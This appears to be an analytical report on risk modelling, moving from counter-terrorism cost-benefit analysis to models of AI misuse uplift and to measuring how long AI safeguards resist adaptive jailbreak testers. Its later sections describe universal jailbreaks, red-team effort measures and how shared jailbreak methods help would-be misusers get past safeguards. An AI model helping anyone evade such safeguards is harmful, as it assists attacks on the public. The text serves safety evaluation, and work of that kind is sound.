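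p × (37.2 − 0.5 × 15.4) = 11

This gives a p of 37 per cent over ten years. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan also changed other values one at a time, and found that the equipment was worth buying if the economic loss from a crash exceeded $74.3 billion, or if the equipment cost less than $13.8 billion. They rounded these thresholds when they briefed officials to avoid the false precision that the National Research Council later criticised in other government models.

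Whether the equipment was worth buying depended heavily on its price and little on some of the most disputed questions, such as how often an airliner would survive a hit. An earlier RAND estimate put the price at $35 billion over ten years. At that price, with the other starting values unchanged, the equipment would not be worth its cost even if an attempt were certain. In this case, a firmer price could settle the decision without agreement on how likely an attack was.

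The starting values assume that deterred attackers do nothing else. Suppose instead that they all attack in some other way that does as much damage as an attempt without the equipment:

p × (37.2 − 0.5 × 15.4 − 0.5 × 37.2) = 10.9 × p

The saving is now less than the $11 billion cost even when p is 100 per cent, so the equipment is never worth buying. If only half of the deterred attackers switch, the threshold is about 54 per cent instead of 37. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan expected attackers to switch to missiles that are not heat-seeking, rocket-propelled grenades, rifles or foreign airlines. They called research on this switching by far the most important work still to do, but left it for a later study.

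At first they presented the results from their starting values, and whichever side the results didn't support objected. Eventually they showed officials a screen with sliders, so each official could adjust the assumptions and see how the answer changed. This clarified what the disagreement was about, though officials still had to decide where to set the sliders.

### Leaving the attack probability out

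Some decisions can be made using only the *conditional risk*, meaning the expected loss if someone attempts an attack. The jamming equipment cuts this from $37.2 billion to $15.4 billion, and an engineer could compare that reduction with a rival device's without knowing how likely an attempt is. Conditional risk alone is not enough to decide whether to buy either device, or whether the money would do more good at a seaport.

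The chance that an attempted attack succeeds can also depend on the defence in a way that engineering tests miss. A new defence may deter careless amateurs but not well-prepared experts. If half the attackers are amateurs who succeed 10 per cent of the time and half are experts who succeed 50 per cent of the time, an average attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. If only the amateurs give up, the average rises to 50 per cent, even though there are fewer successful attacks than before. A defender who looked only at the success rate per attempt would think the defence had made matters worse.

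Nuclear regulators instead specify a *design-basis threat*, which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from insiders. Operators design their security to defeat those attackers, and inspectors can test it with mock assaults, without having to predict whether a real attack will happen.

Describing the attackers still requires a judgement about probability. A regulator who requires a plant to withstand a small armed team but not an armoured division has decided that the second is too unlikely, too expensive to stop or somebody else's job. Attackers who learn the specification may bring more people than it allows for or choose a site that has no specification. Regulators also have to consider separately whether the protection is worth its price, because the specification doesn't cover that.

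### Choices that hold up under many assumptions

RAND's 2005 study drew on a broader approach to planning under what its researchers called deep uncertainty. Planners list many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for a single forecast. Investors who distrust their forecasts similarly spread their money across different investments.

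One version of this minimises *regret*, which is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have cost in the same future. For example, the choice might be between the earlier guard, who costs 10 million a year and halves a 2 billion loss, and emergency planning, which costs 6 million a year and cuts the loss by 30 per cent wherever the attack happens. The table shows the yearly cost plus the expected loss, in millions. "Displaced" means that all of the loss the guard prevents reappears elsewhere.

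| Choice | 0.5% chance of attack, not displaced | 0.5% chance, displaced | 3% chance, not displaced | 3% chance, displaced | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Guard | 15 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 22 |
| Emergency planning | 13 | 13 | 48 | 48 | 8 |

Emergency planning is the best choice in only one of the four futures, but it is never more than 8 million worse than the best choice, because it still works when attackers move. A planner can reach this result without estimating how likely each future is, but the result depends on which futures are in the table. Without the two columns for displaced attacks, the guard would have the smallest maximum regret, at 5 million, and the planner would choose the guard instead.

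## Models that estimate the risk of AI misuse

Some people who want to defraud a company, break into its network or make a biological weapon now ask an AI system for help. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to calculate how much harm this adds. Like models of terrorism, their models estimate how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. But analysts need to estimate each number twice, once with the AI system and once without it.

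### From an attempt to a loss

Suppose that N people attempt a certain kind of attack each year and that a share a of them use AI. Their chance of success is p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, and each success does an average loss of L. The expected yearly loss is:

N × [a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀] × L

*Uplift* is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with using the best alternative. Here it is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance with the AI system and p₀ is the chance with the alternative, though researchers often report the ratio p₁ ÷ p₀ instead. The alternative may be a search engine, a textbook or another AI model, and the better it is, the smaller the uplift.

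In an invented example, 200 people a year attempt a type of fraud, and 40 per cent of them use AI. Attempts succeed 5 per cent of the time without AI and 8 per cent of the time with it, and each success costs the victim €100,000. The expected annual loss is 200 × (0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.05) × €100,000, or €1.24 million, compared with €1 million if nobody used AI. But AI may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Fifty newcomers with an 8 per cent chance of success would add €400,000, which is more than the €240,000 added by improving the existing fraudsters' odds. An experiment that measured only uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI, would not account for the losses caused by newcomers.

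Now suppose the developer adds a *safeguard*, a measure that makes an AI system harder to misuse, and it stops 40 of the original 80 AI users. If those 40 people continue committing fraud without AI, the expected loss falls by €120,000. If they give up fraud, it falls by €320,000. If they switch to an equally good AI model, it doesn't fall.

| Term | What a more capable AI model may do | What a safeguard may do |
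|---|---|---|
| People who try, and how often | Attract people who lacked the skills; let each person try more often | Deter some people |
| Share who use AI | Raise it | Lower it, unless people switch to another model |
| Chance of success without AI | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Chance of success with AI | Raise it | Lower it, if the model refuses to help with a difficult step |
| Loss per success | Raise it, if attackers can take on larger targets | Lower it, if the safeguard blocks the most harmful methods |

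### Ransomware attacks on small firms

The most detailed public models come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states.

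In one scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They steal a firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the yearly loss if AI gave the gangs no significant help. They divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, and gave each step a probability of success. The attack succeeds only if every step does. The most likely values for these probabilities range from 50 to 100 per cent, and their product is 6.4 per cent.

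A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. The researchers also assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add about $165,000 per attack. With ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang and the total cost rounded to $0.8 million, the expected loss is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked whether this estimate was plausible. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believed to be in the trade earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. A company that traces cryptocurrency payments put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The check is rough because the number of people in the trade is also an estimate, but no similar check exists for a catastrophic biological attack.

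To estimate what AI would change, the researchers next measured AI's abilities with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 computer security puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws. For each factor in the scenario, they picked one benchmark and asked experts to estimate the factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Some factors are only weakly related to the benchmark chosen for them. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms, but acknowledged that ransom size probably had little to do with either benchmark.

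The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five fictional experts. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare the two groups. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent.

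Finally, a computer drew a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows the simulated experts' results for the best AI systems of late 2025.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, most likely value | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
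| Chance that a victim pays | 30% | 34% | 12% to 63% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $279,000 to $1.8 million |
| Total loss per year | $102 million | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

The two totals in the last row measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The total without AI is the product of the most likely values, while the total with AI is the peak of a skewed distribution with a long tail of large losses. Multiplying the most likely values for the case with AI gives about $258 million, or 2.5 times the loss without AI. That is a fairer comparison but not a better forecast, because Murray and colleagues warn that a product of most likely values can misrepresent the combined result. They compared averages instead, and found that AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. Human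 experts estimated a much larger increase for this scenario than simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. Part of the apparent benefit to defenders therefore comes from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty, not from their beliefs about attackers.

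For an AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks, the most likely loss in the small-firm scenario rises to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding the steps where AI helps attackers most.

### How far attackers respond in these models

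SaferAI models attackers who respond to AI but not to defences. The number of gangs and attempts can rise as AI improves, whereas attack probabilities were fixed inputs in the US government's bioterrorism model. But Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and that defenders do not improve their security in response. They justify the first assumption by pointing out that people can still get past the safeguards on leading models, and the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

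Each scenario also fixes the target and the method, although a real gang can change both. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Clop group, which used to steal data and encrypt files but now increasingly only steals data. If better backups led other gangs to do the same, a model in which every attack must include encryption would show a success for defenders, even though victims would still be paying to keep their data private. The number of gangs is also set separately in the scenarios for small and large firms, so if a gang moved from small firms to large ones, the modelled number attacking small firms would not fall.

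The researchers suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would be an improvement, but a fixed multiplier would repeat the error of the fixed attack probability. A safeguard would be assigned the same benefit whether the people it stopped gave up or moved to an *open-weight* model. The parameters of such a model are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it without supervision.

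Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a fixed multiplier to account for how a model is released. They estimate the harm that AI adds when a developer offers a model to the public through its own servers, then scale this up or down for other kinds of release. The multiplier is below 1 if only trusted customers have access and can be above 1 if the developer publishes the parameters. They describe all their values as illustrative. The multiplier for one model does not depend on which other models are available, so restricting access gives the same estimated reduction in harm whether or not an equally capable open-weight model exists.

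*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that most current models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. It also discusses a limitation of Bayesian networks, which many of the models use, including SaferAI's. These networks are diagrams in which arrows show which quantities influence which others. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers changing their behaviour in response to a safeguard and the developer then changing the safeguard in response to them.

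Analysts can get round this by repeating the network for each month or by simulating many attackers and defenders who react to one another. Both approaches need more numbers, and the possible relations between quantities grow even faster than the quantities themselves. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. A less demanding alternative is to keep the model static and revise it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

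### Forecasts of biological misuse

Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate the number of attackers or their success rate, so researchers have asked people to estimate the final probability directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely a human-caused epidemic was in 2028. The question covered both deliberate and accidental epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people.

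According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute's report on the study, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

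The two measures lower the estimated risk from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, a fall equal to more than nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But part of that fall comes from DNA screening obstructing people who never use AI, rather than from a reduction in uplift.

The experts did not have to state separately how many people would attempt an attack, how they would go about it or how long they would keep trying. Readers cannot tell from the final percentage whether the experts allowed for attackers who switch to an unguarded model. For terrorism, Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended asking for a new probability under each defence, but this method cannot easily show what would happen if one company strengthened its safeguards and another did not.

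*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's other papers, warns that experts may also give too much weight to dangers they have often heard discussed. Such errors will not be corrected soon by observation, because a decade without an epidemic of this kind would be likely under either estimate.

Luca Righetti has tried to break the risk of AI misuse into parts. Murray and colleagues describe his estimates of how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled a further 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Researchers could measure by experiment how many more students AI enables to do this, but they would also need a figure for how many of those students would want to kill people, which they can't get from a laboratory.

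### Trials of uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare their results. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. AI models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of written questions about laboratory work, but these benchmarks do not test whether a beginner can get useful answers from a model or has the manual skill to follow them. The trial therefore took place in a laboratory, with tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they knew which participants had used AI.

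On the main outcome, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the work, but nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for p₁ ÷ p₀ of roughly 0.2 to 2.8, which is compatible with a doubling but hard to reconcile with a fivefold uplift.

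The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so it can serve as a baseline for later models but not as an estimate of their effect. More capable models might give better advice, and people might learn to use them better. The trial also measured only novices' chance of success. It provides no evidence about trained biologists, people who would persist for years, or how many more people would attempt an attack if they thought AI could help them. A risk model that combined the trial's result with a fixed number of attackers would omit any increase in attempts.

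The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that generalist forecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, such an outbreak would be about twice as likely.

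A fivefold rise in novices' success could be consistent with the forecasters' doubling of total risk if novices account for only part of that risk. If a quarter of the risk came from novices and rose in proportion to their success, while the rest stayed the same, the total would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times as high. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the example shows why a ratio from a laboratory cannot be applied to the whole risk.

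The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of the AI model Beam, describes a newer trial. Novices used either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to help them plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. An expert then scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The comparison made sense for a decision about release, because people who could not use Beam could still use Kimi K3.

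The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. It acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the trial covered only one pathogen. A trial that small could easily have missed a large effect, so it is weak evidence that there is none. The developer treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't will become harder. Jackson and colleagues expect AI to become part of ordinary work in ways that are hard to notice, so records of attacks will no longer show what people achieve without it. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate p₀.

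### Frequent incidents and rare ones

Cyber misuse should be much easier to estimate than biological misuse. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Victims and security companies also publish figures on ransoms and recovery costs. If a model predicted that AI would increase losses tenfold and losses hardly changed, its designers would know something was wrong.

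Smaller errors are harder to detect, because even total losses are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for annual worldwide losses from cybercrime, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individual factors also change quickly, for reasons that may be unrelated to AI. In the surveys behind SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the average payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A fall that large could hide a doubling in the number of successful attacks.

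It is also hard to attribute attacks to AI. Jackson and colleagues note that incident records often omit whether the attacker used AI, or what it contributed. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, so analysts know more about how many attacks succeed than how many are attempted. A rise in losses could come from more attackers, better attacks or weaker defences, and each would call for a different response.

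As Murray and colleagues point out, the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk of biological misuse. It doesn't show how much AI has changed the risk below that limit. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biology and decided that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Trials can improve estimates of the chance that a novice succeeds at certain tasks, but estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, and how they would respond to a safeguard, still depend on judgement.

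Analysts can also observe adaptation in cyber incidents. A developer that blocks a group of fraudsters can look for the same group under new accounts, and investigators may find its next attack elsewhere. So far, the published models make little use of this evidence.

### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supports the AI Act's rules for the most capable AI models. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires companies that sign it to model how systemic risks could lead to harm and to estimate the size of those risks. The methods must be "state of the art", but the Code does not define the term and researchers disagree about what it means. A company could therefore meet this part of the Code with a risk model that leaves out attackers' responses, as long as such models remain the best available.

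California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for how severe an event must be but none for how likely it must be. US civil aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

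Developers' own frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add safeguards or take other precautions. Anterola and colleagues compared the rules on cyber attacks in the latest versions that they examined:

- OpenAI's "High" level applies if a model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It does not require an estimate of harm.
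- Google DeepMind's threshold refers to uplift that would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but gives no figure.
- Anthropic dropped its category for cyber attacks in February 2026, without ever having set a threshold.

A few companies have included numbers in their risk frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Magic, an AI coding company, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. Meta's threshold refers to finding software flaws that would take human experts a month or more, on average. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI proposed a threshold for models that more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out attacks in an early version of its framework, but omitted it from a later version.

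Magic's measure is the most closely related to attackers' decisions, since people may attempt attacks that used to be too expensive. It doesn't estimate how many people would. Meta's measure is easier to test because it needs no information about attackers, but it doesn't show how much harm a model that passed the threshold would do.

### Numerical thresholds

Supporters of numerical risk thresholds argue that they let people compare and check companies' claims. Two companies can both promise to prevent "meaningful uplift" but mean quite different things by it, much as Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different things. Unlike a list of a model's abilities, a number can also show whether a safeguard reduces risk enough. Murray and colleagues add that publishing detailed estimates lets critics identify exactly which figure they dispute.

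The main argument against these models is that their estimates are not good enough. Suppose a regulator prohibited the release of any AI system that would raise losses in SaferAI's ransomware scenario above $1 billion a year. The range for the AI systems of 2025 runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so a system with that range might be far below the limit or well above it. The human and simulated experts also differed so much that a company could influence the result by choosing which experts to ask.

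Another objection is that a model covers only the scenarios its designers included. Several participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that current totals were in effect lower bounds of risk, which are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Anterola and colleagues accept that their thresholds are provisional, and see them as minimum standards that outsiders could audit and companies could tighten.

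Jackson and colleagues suggest that models can be useful even if their totals are wrong. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly loss but rank the same safeguard as more valuable than another. This is reassuring only if the models do not omit the same factor. If neither accounts for displacement, both may give a high rank to a safeguard that merely sends people to another AI system.

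Break-even analysis avoids some of these difficulties. With the most likely values for AI in the ransomware scenario, the average attempt causes about $100,000 in losses, so losses would reach $1 billion a year at about 10,000 attempts. The corresponding estimate of actual attempts is about 2,600. A regulator would have to judge whether AI could lead gangs to make about four times as many attempts, and could watch for signs of an increase. For a biological attack, the losses from a single success might exceed any reasonable limit, and there would be no series of earlier attempts to watch.

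## Measuring how long AI safeguards hold against attackers who adapt

SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers can use an AI system without restriction. To drop that assumption, an analyst needs to know how much a safeguard hinders people trying to get round it. The simplest measure is the *block rate*, which is the share of harmful requests on a tester's fixed list that the system refuses.

### Why a block rate misleads

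A filter's block rate on a fixed list of requests can overstate how much the filter reduces risk, because real attackers will reword a blocked request or ask for something else. If a system's filter blocks 95 per cent of 1,000 listed requests and a new filter blocks 99 per cent, the number that get through drops from 50 to 10, but the risk may not fall by four-fifths. The block rate has the same fault as a fixed attack probability, because it holds the attackers' behaviour constant when the defence changes. A developer could even train the filter on the listed requests until it blocked them all, without the filter getting better at blocking any others.

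Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learns from each refusal should do better. Tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

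An early test showed how much the result depends on what the testers do. In May 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) put two sets of questions to four chatbots. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the chatbots gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when the researchers made five attempts with simple attacks. The chatbots complied less often when asked harmful questions without an attack.

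In an *adaptive test*, the testers know what the safeguards are, revise their attempts after each refusal and have a stated budget of time or money. The main result is how much work it took them to succeed. Fixed lists of attempts are still useful, because rerunning one after every update takes little effort and can quickly show that a change has weakened a safeguard.

### What an adaptive test measures

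A technique for getting an AI system to ignore its safeguards is called a *jailbreak*. To judge how serious one is, an analyst needs four quantities:

- **Effort** is the number of hours of expert work, or the amount of money, that the testers spend before their first success.
- **Breadth** is the share of harmful requests on which the same technique works. A *universal jailbreak* works on all or most of them.
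- **Quality** is how useful the answers are. An answer that omits a crucial step may count as a success in a simple tally but be little help to an attacker.
- **Time to repair** runs from when a jailbreak starts to work until the developer has noticed it and closed the gap.

A safeguard that experts can break in an hour may leave little risk if the technique works on only one request and the developer repairs the flaw the same day. One that takes them 50 hours to break may leave more risk if the technique then works on every request for six months.

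FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four AI models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones 385, about 12 times as many per attack. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they yielded 18 and 231, about 26 times as many per attack. A report of how many attacks failed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who designed them.

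### What a failed search shows

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that finding one would cost more than $14,200. This conclusion is slightly too strong. If a search found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average cost of $7,100 each, it would still find none about 14 per cent of the time after spending $14,200. The result does make an average cost of $1,000 very unlikely, but only for attacks like the ones FAR.AI tried, which it drew from publicly documented techniques and described as a basic set.

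Other people may succeed where one team failed. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to the news site CybersecAsia. Anthropic later changed the model's safeguards, so the two teams may have tested different versions.

How long a safeguard holds also depends on how many people are trying to break it. Suppose that a skilled team needs 500 hours on average to get past a safeguard, with the same chance of success in every hour. A team that has 100 hours has only an 18 per cent chance of success, so it will probably report that the safeguard held. If 20 equally skilled groups each spend 100 hours trying after the release, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them gets through. The first team's failure shows only that this team could not break the safeguard in 100 hours.

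### Recent results

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later model as the earlier one. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of testers, reported an increase of about the same size in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), where he said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

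Such a figure applies to one kind of misuse, not to the whole model. Davies said his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the improvements to developers' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable.

The institute's newest published figure, from spring 2026, is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six-hour figure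 therefore applies only to the safeguards before the update, and how long the updated ones would hold is unknown.

In recent adaptive tests, testers have found ways past even the best-defended systems. These tests include work the institute listed in *Updates on AISI's work* in February 2026.

Developers also publish their own results. In November 2026, OpenAI released a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The company had found that the models' resistance to jailbreaks was worse than in earlier results, so it adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly but described the problem as only partly mitigated. The setback fits Davies's view that a more capable model is not automatically harder to jailbreak. But a comparison with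 an older model does not measure how much work an attacker would need to do.

### The institute's principles

A developer who knows that a safeguard takes six hours to break still has to decide whether six hours is enough. In 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for reaching such a decision:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
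2. List the safeguards. Some prevent users from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers off the system altogether, and others maintain the rest as new jailbreaks appear.
3. Collect evidence that they work, from adaptive tests as well as fixed lists. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly, because a safeguard that holds at release may fail later.
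5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let others criticise the reasoning.

These steps make it harder for a developer to choose a standard after seeing the results, but they do not determine how many hours are enough. The institute acknowledged in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers need a way to connect test results to a level of risk, and it worked with outside researchers on one possible method.

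### From testers' hours to remaining risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole calculation for a hypothetical developer. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one aims to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. The attackers work alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A plan counts as an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

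Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Testers then try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant, and the developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each tester showing how many requests they have fulfilled over time.

The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their record. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust this time for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

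The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the total time that an attacker would spend evading safeguards to get r answers. A model of the attackers converts this time into risk:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success if they spend time t. The developer calculates the risk once with no AI assistant and once with the safeguarded one, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve for the assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, since subtracting that risk would not show what the assistant adds.)

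To get the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer starts with the curve for the same assistant without safeguards and delays each point on it by the time spent on evasion:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests that an attacker makes per day. Suppose a plan needs answers to 30 requests, and Q is 2. Without safeguards, the attacker has all the answers after 15 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 35, and some attackers will have given up by then.

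The adaptive test supplies only E(r). Specialists have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances of success, using tests of the assistant's abilities for some of these estimates. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn developers to treat its results with caution if a decision depends on its details.

The model's attackers adapt in some ways but not others. They may run out of patience, but the number of attempts per year is fixed, whatever the safeguards. They also keep making the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes. If it took 200 days, a sensible attacker would go back to textbooks, but the model's attackers would keep trying to evade the safeguards. The formula could then give a lower risk with the safeguarded assistant than with no assistant. An analyst can avoid this by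 never letting the chance of success with the assistant fall below the chance without it.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that make each one conservative.

### When one attacker shares a method

Attackers' patience can matter as much as the strength of the safeguard. As an invented example, suppose that the extra time would-be misusers are willing to spend on getting past a safeguard follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The share who will put up with c days of extra work is then:

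Share still trying = e^(−c/10)

If a safeguard takes 20 days of work to defeat, e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, of attackers are still trying at that point. If someone shares a working method and the time needed falls to 2 days, 82 per cent remain, which is six times as many people, even though neither the AI system nor anyone's patience has changed.

Among ten would-be misusers, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one is willing to spend 20 days finding a jailbreak. If that person publishes the method, the others need only 2 days each. Clymer and colleagues note that the person who finds and shares a jailbreak may not intend any harm, so even if all the misusers are impatient, they could benefit from a patient hobbyist's work.

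The test before release estimates how much effort someone starting from nothing needs to get past the safeguards. The average effort over a year also depends on how long shared methods keep working. The table assumes that would-be misusers start at a steady rate through the year and that each needs the amount of effort required on the day they start.

| Days in the year when a shared method works | Average share still trying if the safeguard otherwise costs 20 days | If it otherwise costs 40 days |
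|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 2% |
| 30 | 19% | 8% |
| 180 | 47% | 41% |

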